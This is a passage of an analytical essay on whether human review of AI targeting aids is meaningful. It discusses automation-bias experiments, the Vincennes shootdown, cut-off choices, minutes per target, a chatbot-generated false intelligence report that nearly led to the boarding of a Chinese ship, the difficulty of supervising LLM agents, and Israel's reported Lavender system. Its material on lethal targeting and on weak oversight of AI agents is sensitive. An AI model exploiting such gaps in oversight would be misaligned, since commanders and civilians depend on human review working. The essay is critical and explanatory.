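The experiment has other limits. The participants were cadets rather than serving officers, and sorting drawings of aircraft is far simpler than deciding whether a man belongs to an armed group. The design could not test errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only if they received advice. The three years between the samples may also matter, since chatbots became widely used in that time. The researchers reply that the aircraft task doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. That is true, but people's trust in the adviser may depend on it.

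Two features of the study probably made the cadets look more independent than reviewers of real nominations would be. The cadets committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a reviewer normally sees the recommendation first. The advice was also wrong about half the time, and if Lyell and Coiera are right about reliability, people should be less alert to errors from a system that rarely makes them.

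### Other experiments on identification

The public sample came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a larger study in which Horowitz and Kahn gave the aircraft task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, people who know a little to overestimate it, and people who know a lot to rely on it about as much as they should.

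The results followed roughly that curve. Participants with the least background in AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The figure rose to 25 percent for those with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. The last figure is shaky because few participants had that much background, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

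These percentages don't measure automation bias directly, since they include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one. Horowitz and Kahn report a more useful result for participants who had done badly in practice. Of the changes that either fixed or introduced a mistake, about half were fixes among those with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70 percent among those with the most. This suggests that knowledge of AI helps some people tell good advice from bad. It only partly conflicts with the West Point analysis, which looked for a straight-line effect and could have missed a curved one.

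People who did well in practice were also less likely to change their answer after AI advice. Those who got every practice round right changed it 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right.

People deferred to the machine far more often in a different task. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants played the part of a drone operator, and the researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children. They saw eight images in succession, each for 0.65 seconds and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, they answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

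The robot disagreed at random in half of the rounds. When it did, participants reversed their identification 58 percent of the time in the first experiment, which had 135 people, and 67 percent of the time in the second, which had 423. In the second experiment, 65 percent of participants' first answers were right, but only 41 percent of their final answers were right after the robot disagreed. A humanlike robot swayed people only slightly more than a machine that showed its verdict in a text box.

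Holbrook and colleagues' percentages cover only disagreements, while West Point's published rates include rounds in which the participant and the AI agreed, so comparing the two overstates the contrast. It probably matters more that participants could still compare the aircraft with a guide, whereas the symbol had vanished and people had to rely on a memory they weren't sure of. On average they rated their confidence in their first answer at about 55 out of 100, and the less confident they were, the more readily they changed their answer.

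It is unclear whether this was overtrust. The robot had told participants that it could be wrong, but nothing showed them how often it was. Someone who is barely confident and assumes the robot is competent might sensibly change their answer. Holbrook and colleagues also stress that the task did not model real military procedures, and participants did not need military experience. The result is still worrying for AI-DSS that nominate people, because a reviewer often has nothing as concrete as a wing shape to check a score against.

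### What officers say about trusting AI

Officers express a good deal of caution. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, experienced officers from whose ranks the US military draws its generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology in a large war and rated their trust in each system. The descriptions varied at random in features such as the system's precision, its autonomy and the number of civilian deaths.

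On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.68 for systems that shared control with people and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. It was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.47 for those that caused the most civilian deaths. International regulation also raised trust. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," then added that AI was a big part of the future. Lushenko also cites a 2025 study in which senior British officers weighed largely similar considerations.

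These answers count against the idea that officers are naive enthusiasts, but they are weaker evidence of what officers would do with an actual recommendation. Lushenko told them how many civilians had died, which nobody knows when approving a strike. In Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, he says that he had nearly 100 usable responses and that the sample doesn't represent the US military. People can also defer to a machine they say they distrust, as happened among the Canadian judges and lawyers surveyed about risk-assessment software.

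### The Patriot and the Vincennes

Two military disasters often serve as examples of opposite dangers. In both, people had to decide under pressure what a machine had detected, though neither involved modern AI.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three aircrew. Jovchevski and colleagues treat this as automation bias, in which the operators followed the system's threat classification even though they had noticed that it was unreliable and that some of its displays were wrong. Horowitz and Kahn describe a more complicated chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and grew worse because of the established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings. The operators may well have trusted the machine too much, but an operator who leaves the automatic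 settings on because that is the unit's practice is also deferring to the organisation.

In the other case, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter, and 290 people died, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin use the case in *What is Human in Judgment?* to show the harm of algorithm aversion. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as civilian and that the crew rejected this output.

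The official inquiry contradicts them on this point. In the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type and that people had to make that judgement. But its sensor data were accurate. They showed the aircraft climbing, and the ship's main radar recorded only a Mode III signal, the kind that civilian aircraft transmit.

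The mistake began when an operator picked up a different signal, a military Mode II code that probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and announced an F-14. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that the officer coordinating air defence accepted this because Iranian military aircraft were known to transmit both codes. The officer had a sailor check the civilian flight timetable. The room was dark, the flight was late and the timetable crossed a time zone, and the sailor reported that no flight was due.

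A crew member then reported several times that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although his own display would have shown it climbing. The captain's main adviser on air threats could have checked this on the console in front of him. Instead, he passed the report on, and later said he "had no reason to doubt them". The captain was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and relied on what his officers told him.

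A medical team that assisted the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation for the false reports. Someone convinced that an attack is under way may misperceive or reject data that don't fit. The senior reviewers disagreed about how much the reports mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it settled the matter, since an aircraft at the true altitude could still have attacked.

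The Vincennes is a poor example of algorithm aversion because the ship's system made no recommendation for the crew to reject. The crew trusted one reading too much, attached it to the wrong aircraft and ignored better data from the same ship, relying mostly on one another. The case does show that accurate information on a screen can't prevent a mistake if the people making the decision don't look at it.

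### From individuals to organisations

On the present evidence, people do not automatically accept a machine's recommendations. At least among the cadets, most participants in the aircraft experiments kept a correct answer when an AI contradicted it. But deference is common enough to matter, and it seems to grow when people are unsure and have little evidence to check. No participant had a superior waiting for an answer or a colleague who had already approved the target.

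Organisations can produce the same errors without any bias in their staff. *What is Human in Judgment?* suggests that standard procedures could tell personnel to trust an AI system more than its accuracy warrants. Officers who followed such procedures would approve wrong targets even if they judged the system's accuracy correctly, and the fault would lie with whoever wrote the procedures. The researchers suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory.

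Fear of blame can also lead operators to follow software they doubt. Jovchevski and colleagues note that doctors who prescribe against the advice of a system called NarxCare risk being labelled "overprescribers" and may lose their licence. None of the experiments measured this kind of pressure.

Military organisations also depend on people accepting one another's work. In the US Department of Defense inquiry, Crowe defended the Vincennes's captain by arguing that nobody can double-check every piece of data during combat and that commanders have to rely on their subordinates. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, argues that militaries should focus less on a model's reliability alone and more on how well people and machines work as a team.

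The source of a machine's recommendation can become less obvious as it moves through the targeting cycle. The analyst sees a nomination from the software, but the commander may see a target folder from a trusted analyst. A commander who distrusts AI could therefore approve the software's choice without feeling that they had deferred to a machine.

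## What the reviewer sees and how much time there is

Before a candidate target reaches the person who approves it, software and other staff have selected which candidates to show and how much of the evidence to include. A commander who distrusts AI and reads every file can therefore still approve a wrong target if nothing in the file points to the error.

### Which candidates appear

Armed forces collect far more data than anyone can look at, so something has to filter it. Davidovic describes Lattice, the US defence company Anduril's command system, which merges feeds from thousands of sensors into one picture. Anduril advertises that Lattice does this by "automatically classifying, evaluating, and prioritizing data". Users see only the data that the software ranks highly enough to show.

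The omissions can follow a pattern. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would perform poorly in Russia or Germany because the landscapes differ. In an unfamiliar war zone, such a model might miss many vehicles, and a reviewer couldn't tell from the list of vehicles it found.

Filtering also makes the wrong candidates on the list look more convincing. Suppose software searches images of 100,000 lorries for the ten that carry rocket launchers. It finds all ten and wrongly flags one in every thousand ordinary lorries. That puts about 100 ordinary lorries on the list, ten times the number of real launchers. Each was flagged because it looks like a launcher, perhaps because it carries a load of pipes. A reviewer who asks whether the picture looks like a rocket launcher will keep answering yes. A sharp-eyed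 reviewer may spot some of the errors, but will need a different kind of evidence to catch the rest, such as where the lorry came from.

People filtered evidence long before software did, and they missed a great deal. If one analyst would need 85 years to review a day of one company's satellite imagery, a list made without software would come from analysts who saw only a tiny part of the data. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants legal limits on AI in weapons but calls Maven the clearest example of automation that improves accuracy and reduces analysts' errors in a supporting role. A filter can improve the list overall and still leave mistakes that the reviewer would struggle to find.

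### Where the cut-off falls

A system that scores people from 0 to 1 produces a list of suspected fighters only after someone chooses a cut-off. The made-up figures below show how much depends on that choice.

| Cut-off | People on the list | Fighters | Civilians | Civilians as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 500 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 4,000 | 2,200 | 1,800 | 45% |

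Choosing a row is a policy decision that the data can't settle, because it depends on how many fighters a military is willing to miss to keep civilians off the list. Once someone has chosen a cut-off, the software can give everyone above it the same label. A headquarters that runs short of targets can lower the cut-off from 0.9 to 0.8 and gain 1,000 new "fighters" without learning anything new about them.

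The overall error rate also doesn't show that errors are more common near the cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.8, 75 percent of the people on the list are fighters, but only 600 of the 1,000 people added when the cut-off fell are. An officer who hears that the list is 75 percent accurate will overrate the evidence against each of those 1,000 people. The officer may also misread the score itself, since a score of 0.85 need not mean an 85 percent chance that the person is a fighter.

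In an article for the Lieber Institute, Greipl argues that an output can affect how soldiers categorise people even if it never formally classifies anyone. She worries that users will overlook the difference between a probability score, which describes how closely someone resembles other people, and legal reasoning, which must be about that particular person. In one of her examples, a system that looks for threats in how people walk may flag a civilian with a disability because the training data didn't include their way of walking. Greipl expects such errors to go unnoticed when they fit what the reviewer already believed.

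A numerical cut-off has an advantage over analysts' own judgment because superiors can inspect it, argue about it and change it. Analysts also have to decide how much suspicion is enough, but their standards may vary from person to person or slip during a long shift without anyone writing them down. A written cut-off helps only if whoever sets it knows roughly how many civilians each possible number would put on the list. The reviewer also needs to see how close a person's score is to the cut-off, because a label alone doesn't show that the case was marginal.

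### How sources and dates get lost

A target folder might contain an intercepted call from yesterday, a photograph from last year and an informant's guess. If a summary reduces them to "weapons store, high confidence", the reader can't tell that the photograph is old or that the case rests mostly on the guess. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) reports that the record behind the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, was out of date, and that Palantir has since changed Maven so that it re-examines the underlying intelligence before it makes a recommendation.

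The best-documented case of lost sources occurred in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. An intelligence report circulated in the US military with the finding that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military prepared to intercept the ship. In September, CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the finding was false and had come from an analyst's use of AI.

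Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) relays CNN's account of the error. An analyst at Special Operations Command received information about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii and entered it into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

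Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes a CNN article reporting that officials looked more closely at the intelligence only when military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board. They found that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. One of CNN's sources called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

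Using AI to format the report may have mattered as much as the chatbot's original mistake about the cargo, because the formatting removed signs that might have made a reader suspicious. An officer who received a chatbot's answer pasted into an email would probably have asked where it came from, but a standard intelligence report normally means that a trained analyst has weighed the sources. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

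CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. A former senior official said the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones. Keating points out that the public account doesn't explain exactly how the analyst used AI to reach the conclusion or how officials discovered the error. The chatbot may have given caveats that the analyst left out, or a confident answer that the analyst never compared with the manifest. The story also rests on four anonymous sources. The Pentagon and the Pacific branch of Special Operations Command did not respond to CNN, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) had no immediate comment from US Central Command.

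The most important fact for judging human review is how officials found the error. The safeguards worked, though very late, if a routine check before every boarding exposed it, but the military was lucky if it was found only because one officer happened to have doubts.

Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, although nobody outside the military knows what contrary evidence the analyst had. The term poorly describes the officers who prepared the boarding, who apparently learned that AI was involved only when they looked into the sources. Until then they were trusting a colleague's work, so training them to be more sceptical of machines would have made little difference.

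This weakness didn't begin with AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now studies wargames at Stanford University, told Keating that there have always been bad intelligence officers who don't question where their data came from. In her view, AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while having "so much less visibility into where the data is coming from". Older tools could also separate a claim from its source, since a name in a spreadsheet cell doesn't show who put it there or why. According to a Lawfare review of a book about Project Maven, US forces in Afghanistan soon after the attacks of September 2001 kept the names of al-Qaeda targets in Excel tables and drew the links between people in PowerPoint.

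Better software could attach a source and a date to every claim. But that helps only if the links survive when someone copies the text into another document, and if the staff who receive it open them. Schuler notes CNN's finding that US military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

The plan to board the ship also had two protections that many strikes lack. A confrontation with China is serious enough to make senior officials double-check the plan, which they are less likely to do for one building on a long list. A boarding party can also inspect the cargo before doing anything irreversible, while a missile crew learns of a mistake about the target only after the strike.

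### Checks that everyone leaves to someone else

Many people handle a target before a strike, and each answers a different question. Suppose an analyst nominates a building as a barracks. The military lawyer considers whether it would be lawful to attack a barracks there. The weapons specialist works out which bomb would destroy a barracks with the least damage to the houses around it. The aircrew confirms that the coordinates match the building. They may all do their jobs well without anyone asking whether the building is still a barracks, because each of them relies on the target folder for that.

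Some division of labour is unavoidable, since a lawyer can't redo an imagery analyst's work for every target. But the number of people involved can make the checking look more thorough than it is. Four reviewers who each catch half of all errors, independently of one another, let through only one error in 16. If each relaxes because there are three others and catches only one error in ten, about two-thirds get through. A single reviewer who knows that nobody else will check, and who catches half, lets through fewer errors than those four.

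Even four diligent reviewers don't help much if they all read the same summary, because they will all miss any error it doesn't show. If a second unit then copies the mistaken claim into its own report, later readers may think that two sources agree.

In the case of the ship, the officers who received the intelligence report could reasonably have assumed that someone had compared its conclusion with the manifest. It is not known whether they assumed this. An organisation can avoid the problem by making one person responsible for confirming what each target is. In the US targeting cycle, vetting by the intelligence agencies comes closest to this, but it is optional.

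### Minutes per target

Tracing a claim back to its source takes time. On 16 September 2026, two days before CNN published its story, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, as Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported. A simple formula gives the average time available:

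minutes per target = reviewers × hours × 60 ÷ targets

Keating cites a Bloomberg report that US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, in a barrage that Maven made possible. The staffing in the table below is hypothetical.

| Arrangement for 1,000 targets | Average time per target |
|---|---|
| 20 reviewers always on duty for 24 hours, one reviewer per target | 28.8 minutes |
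| The same 20, but two reviewers check each target separately | 14.4 minutes for each reviewer |
| One approving officer for 24 hours | 86 seconds |
| 20 reviewers working thirty eight-hour days beforehand | 4.8 hours |

The 86 seconds and the 28.8 minutes describe the same headquarters, so a critic could quote the first figure and a defender the second. A reviewer with the original material at hand could examine many targets properly in 28.8 minutes, but an officer with 86 seconds can read a short summary and hardly open the sources behind it. Even 86 seconds is more than four times the 20 seconds that Israeli analysts reportedly spent on some targets in Gaza.

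Both averages overstate the time reviewers have. Keeping twenty reviewers on duty at all times would take about 60 people on eight-hour shifts, all working without breaks or meetings. The lone officer would have to stay awake for 24 hours. Targets also tend to arrive in bunches, so reviewers may have far less than the average time when the work is heaviest.

An officer with 86 seconds may still be doing the job well enough. If 20 people have already examined the targets properly, the officer may only need to confirm that they did so and settle any disagreements. But those 20 people are then doing the substantive review, and a military that wants to show that people really decide would have to describe what they did, because the officer's signature is very little evidence of it.

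Americans for Responsible Innovation warn that shortened decision times turn supervision into rubber-stamping, even where an operator can intervene. They want Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence. Five seconds might be enough to stop an obvious mistake, but not to check a source.

### What the military can answer

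Applying the formula to the day of the strikes can badly understate the time per target if most of the review took place earlier. A planned opening attack is largely deliberate targeting, so staff should have found and vetted many of its targets well before the war. As the last row of the table shows, thirty working days would give the same 20 reviewers almost five hours per target, ten times as long as they would have on the first day.

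Early vetting is a strong reply to the charge that nobody had time to review the targets, but a weaker defence of the information used, because it goes out of date. A barracks that an analyst confirmed two years ago may have closed. Someone has to check shortly before the strike whether anything has changed, and the shorter times apply to that check. Comparing a new photograph with an old one might take only a few minutes, so a day could be enough if recent photographs exist and somebody has already found them. But as a war goes on and the prepared list runs out, more of the targets will be new, and staff will have to do the whole review at wartime speed.

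Automation may also free time for the difficult cases. Twenty reviewers on duty for 24 hours have 28,800 minutes between them. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 targets are straightforward, such as tanks in open country, and software helps the reviewers deal with each in five minutes. That leaves 24,300 minutes for the other 100, or about four hours each. Hardly any target would get close to the average of 28.8 minutes.

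The plan works only if someone can tell which targets are difficult. A former barracks that now houses a clinic may look straightforward because the records all agree. If the software sorts the targets, its sorting also determines which ones get five minutes, and a target it wrongly classes as simple will get the least attention.

### Twenty people in place of two thousand

Maven's best-known staffing figure bears on whether people use the saved time for checking. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for a Georgetown University research centre, describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The study is the source of the claim that about 20 people using Maven matched a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, a US advocacy group, says they matched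 the earlier cell's "level of efficiency".

The comparison is between exercises and a real war. It measures how efficiently the staff handled targets, but not how many of the targets were wrong. Twenty people might match the output of 2,000 while making fewer mistakes, or many more.

If output stays the same and the staff falls from 2,000 to 20, the human time per target falls by 99 percent. Much of the lost time may have been drudgery. Drew Cukor recalled that analysts before Maven spent only 3 percent of their time on analysis. If the same was true of the whole 2003 cell, its 2,000 members did as much analysis as 60 people working on nothing else. Twenty people who spent all their time on analysis would do only a third as much. This is a rough calculation, since Cukor was not describing that cell and many of its members may not have been analysts. But it suggests that removing drudgery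 can't make up for such a large cut in staff unless some of the people who leave the cell check targets elsewhere.

Fewer manual steps can also mean fewer mistakes. The Georgetown study, as quoted by C4ISRNET, describes the firing process without Maven as "manual and riddled with inefficiencies and the potential for errors". Someone who copies coordinates between systems can mistype a digit, and software that transfers them automatically removes that risk.

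According to the study, the ultimate goal is for the system and the soldiers who use it to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. A commander who personally made every decision would have 3.6 seconds for each. The figure is an aspiration, and tactical decisions presumably include small matters such as where to send a drone, so it doesn't mean the Army wants to approve a strike every 3.6 seconds. But a commander who wants to reach that pace has to decide which choices deserve more than a few seconds, and strikes on people or buildings are obvious candidates.

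The military's own records could show whether its account or the critics' is closer to the truth. The most useful facts would be the date someone first vetted each target and the date someone last confirmed it with new information. Computer logs could show how long reviewers kept each file open and whether they looked at the original sources. Staffing records could show where people went once they no longer had to collect data. If the records show recent checks, frequent use of the sources and longer reviews for difficult targets, the military's account is largely right. If most approvals took seconds and reviewers rarely opened anything beyond the summary, the critics are right, however long ago the planning began.

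These records would still not show whether reviewers could recognise a wrong target. To find out, the military would need to compare how often they rejected wrong recommendations and right ones. Both accounts could also be true of the same day, if reviewers checked the prepared targets carefully and hastily approved those that turned up late.

### When the software plans its own search

So far, the software has produced something definite for a person to check, such as a labelled image or a score. With an agent built on a language model, the user instead sets a goal, and the model makes a plan, uses other tools to carry it out, checks the results and tries again until it assesses the goal as met. Davidovic argues that people can't supervise such a process step by step.

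Her example is a commander who believes a hostage is on one of several trucks and asks the system in plain words to work out which. Without having been programmed for this question, the agent chooses which cameras and sensors to consult, and it may detect that three cameras recorded a small amount of blue consistent with the hostage's clothing. It then names the most likely truck and gives its reasons. Earlier systems could hardly have done this, because someone had to program their goals in advance.

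These same abilities let the agent make many small judgements that people used to make. If radar puts a vehicle at 45 miles per hour and a camera puts one at 38, the agent may conclude that both are tracking the same vehicle. If its stored data show that a similar radar pattern came before an ambush, it may raise its estimate of the threat in an area it rated as quiet six hours earlier. It may also break an order such as "maintain air superiority" into smaller tasks and reorder them when the situation changes. Each choice affects what the commander eventually sees, and a single answer may depend on many of them.

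A rule that the agent must consult a person when it is unsure doesn't fully solve this, because the language model has to interpret what counts as unsure. People also can't watch every step as it happens. Davidovic expects they would need another AI system to monitor the agent, and that system would have to interpret events too. She leaves open whether people who supervise agents that supervise other agents would exercise enough control.

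Some defenders reply that people exercise their judgement earlier, when they design and test the agent. Davidovic accepts that people need not decide every step. But an agent that sets its own smaller goals and draws on its memory can act in ways far from what its developers or the commander had in mind. Their intentions then no longer explain why a particular target was struck.

A better answer is that nobody needs to review every step, because checking a conclusion is often easier than reaching it. A commander can check the agent's answer about the hostage by looking at the three recordings. Commanders never followed every step of a human analyst's reasoning either. Engineers can also set some limits in ordinary code, so that they don't depend on the agent's interpretation. For instance, the code could block a nomination until a person has opened the original sources. Davidovic herself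 recommends including parts that the language model does not interpret.

This answer is convincing when the conclusion rests on something a person can look at, such as a rocket launcher in a photograph. It is much less convincing when the conclusion rests on an absence. If an agent reports that it found no sign of civilians in a building, the reviewer has no recording to open. To check the claim, someone has to search again, including in the material the agent set aside.

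Davidovic finds no public evidence that Lattice uses such an agent, but the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for developing such agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The incident with the Chinese ship apparently involved nothing so advanced. According to the public account, an analyst used AI twice, and the mistake still wasn't caught before aircraft were in the air.

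## Israel's use of Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

In Gaza, the software produced either a building to strike or a number beside a person's name, which is much simpler than an AI agent's output. The Israeli military and some of its intelligence officers disagree about whether anyone properly checked this output. They mostly disagree about the first weeks of the war that followed the 7 October 2023 attack, in which Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel and abducted about 240.

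### The three systems

According to press reports gathered by Human Rights Watch (2024), Gospel's lists of structures to attack included tunnels and other military sites, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets" (civilian structures that the military attacks to shock people into pressuring Hamas). Outsiders know little about how Gospel generates its lists.

Israel attacked far more targets than in earlier wars. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) cites the army's figure of 15,000 targets attacked in the first 35 days, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023), a report for the US broadcaster NPR, puts the total at more than 22,000 by mid-December 2023. Neither figure shows how many of the targets came from Gospel.

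Lavender gives almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Woodcock, a lawyer, and Rehak, a computer scientist (2026), explain that the system uses positive-unlabelled learning. The developers start with a small group of confirmed militants and a large population whose status they don't know. The algorithm finds patterns in the data on the confirmed group and scores everyone else by how closely they match. Since the training data contain no confirmed civilians, the developers need a separate check to find out how often the system mistakes a civilian for a fighter.

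Human Rights Watch points to a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the head of Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, which describes a very similar machine. Sariel's examples of suspicious signs include sharing a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses. These signs are probably much less useful in a war, when civilians flee their homes and borrow each other's phones.

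The third system, the phone-tracking tool "Where's Daddy?", reportedly alerts operators when a marked person enters their family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm other technical details. It also warns that a phone's location does not reliably show where its owner is, and that location data are often too imprecise to show which building someone is in.

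### What six officers said

Yuval Abraham's investigation for +972 Magazine, *‘Lavender’* (2024), relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and had first-hand experience of using AI to find people to attack. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that Abraham divides his sources into whistleblowers who feel they have committed crimes and officers who see nothing wrong with what they did. People with such different motives are less likely to exaggerate in the same direction, but all six accounts reached the public through Abraham. He shared them with The Guardian before publication, so its article *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) does not confirm them independently.

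The officers said that in earlier wars the military bombed only senior commanders in their homes. An officer first had to build a case against each one, and The Guardian's sources said that a legal adviser then approved it. After 7 October, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever their rank. Israel had not routinely tracked junior members, so it had no case files on them. The army used Lavender to produce the names, and at its peak the system flagged 37,000 people, according to four of the officers.

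About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked several hundred people Lavender had flagged. They judged that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas, and the army approved the system for general use. From then on, the officers said, they had to treat a name from Lavender essentially as an order. Nobody required them to ask why it had flagged someone or to look at the underlying intelligence.

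The officer's one remaining identity check was to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each check and did dozens a day. Listening to the person's voice could be enough. If the target was a man, B. had permission to bomb him, subject to a separate examination of the expected civilian deaths.

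The officers knew that Lavender could mistakenly flag police, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, or someone with the same name and nickname as a fighter. B. said that most of its mistakes came from fighters who had given their phone to a son, a brother or some other man, whom the military then bombed at home with his family. Checking that the target was male could not catch any of these mistakes.

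One officer said that the military allowed strikes expected to kill up to 20 civilians for each junior operative, and another put the limit at 15. The officers said it accepted more than 100 for some senior commanders. Before this war, the military accepted no civilian deaths when killing a low-ranking fighter. By comparison, an American general told a defence magazine that in the campaign against ISIS he needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians, and that the usual limit for a low-level commander was zero.

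### How firm the numbers are

The 10 percent error rate is better supported than most figures in this debate because it comes from a random sample. A sample of 300, for example, would put the true rate between about 7 and 13 percent. The larger uncertainty is what the checkers counted as correct. An officer who worked with the team that trained Lavender said its training data included civil defence workers labelled "Hamas operative". If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct identification.

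The sample also measured accuracy only at the cut-off the unit was using at the time. B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", which would have added weaker cases. The peak list of 37,000 therefore probably contained more than the 3,700 wrong names that a 10 percent error rate implies. The Guardian cites pre-war estimates of 25,000 to 30,000 members for Hamas's military wing. If the list was meant to cover only Hamas fighters, at least 7,000 names, or 19 percent, would be wrong even if it included all 30,000. The minimum could be lower because Lavender also looked for members of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. But Lavender surely missed some fighters, which would raise the minimum.

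The 20-second figure comes from a single officer. +972 attributes both the figure and a remark about trusting the machine more than a grieving soldier to B., while the Guardian attributes them to two different people. The discrepancy is small, but the number of sources matters because so much of the later debate relies on this figure. The finding that officers checked only whether a target was male is better supported, since several officers described it. It is also more damaging, because an officer who spent ten minutes on that check would catch no more errors than B. did.

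The officers gave dates that don't fit together well. B. described attacks in the first week on junior militants whom AI had marked, before the army approved Lavender's general use. Another officer, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. A third said that the whole Lavender list went into the tracking system a few weeks later, when Israeli brigades entered Gaza. Each may have known about only one unit or period. Nobody outside the military can say how many people died because Lavender flagged them, and Human Rights Watch could not establish when or how widely the military used any of these tools.

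### Was this substantive review?

If B.'s account is accurate, his approval was symbolic on the question of whether the man was a fighter. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He had no independent evidence of the man's status, had no time to look for any, and had been instructed to accept Lavender's classification, so he would have approved a wrongly flagged man as readily as a real fighter.

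The separate examination of civilian deaths could stop a strike. B. said that when the limit on civilian deaths fell to five after the first week, attacking became very difficult, because officers could not bomb a house if the whole family was home. The limit later rose again. People could therefore still block an attack, but because of who else was in the house rather than because the target was innocent. But B. also said that in the first week officers didn't really count the people in each house, since they couldn't tell who was home.

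Human decisions also mattered where nobody seems to have supervised them. One officer said he once added about 1,200 names to the tracking system "totally of my own accord", because the number of attacks had fallen. In retrospect he thought the decision was serious, and he said that such decisions were not made at high levels. He exercised real judgment in adding the batch, but this did not establish whether any particular name belonged to a fighter.

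### The Israeli military's reply

The Israeli military (IDF) rejects the officers' account. It calls Lavender "simply a database" and denies using AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one. Under its directives, analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. Staff must also weigh the expected military advantage of each strike against the expected civilian harm, which would rule out a fixed allowance of 15 or 20 deaths. The IDF adds that Hamas places its fighters and weapons among civilians, which the six officers largely accepted.

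The military's denial of any predictive system is hard to reconcile with a lecture that the head of data science and AI at its Unit 8200 gave in 2023, before the war. He described a machine-learning tool for finding people who resembled known militants, and said that his unit ranked the results and set the threshold. Human Rights Watch believes that the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology.

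He also stressed that people made the final decisions, so the IDF may mean that the software only ranks people and an analyst decides who is a fighter. Whether this is accurate depends on what the analysts did. The directives set out what they were supposed to do, but the officers say they had approval to skip it in the first weeks. Review logs from October and November 2023 could settle the matter, but the IDF has not published them. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF opens its systems to outsiders. From the available evidence, it judges that the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

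The scale is less disputed. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce large numbers of targets.

### The Washington Post's investigation

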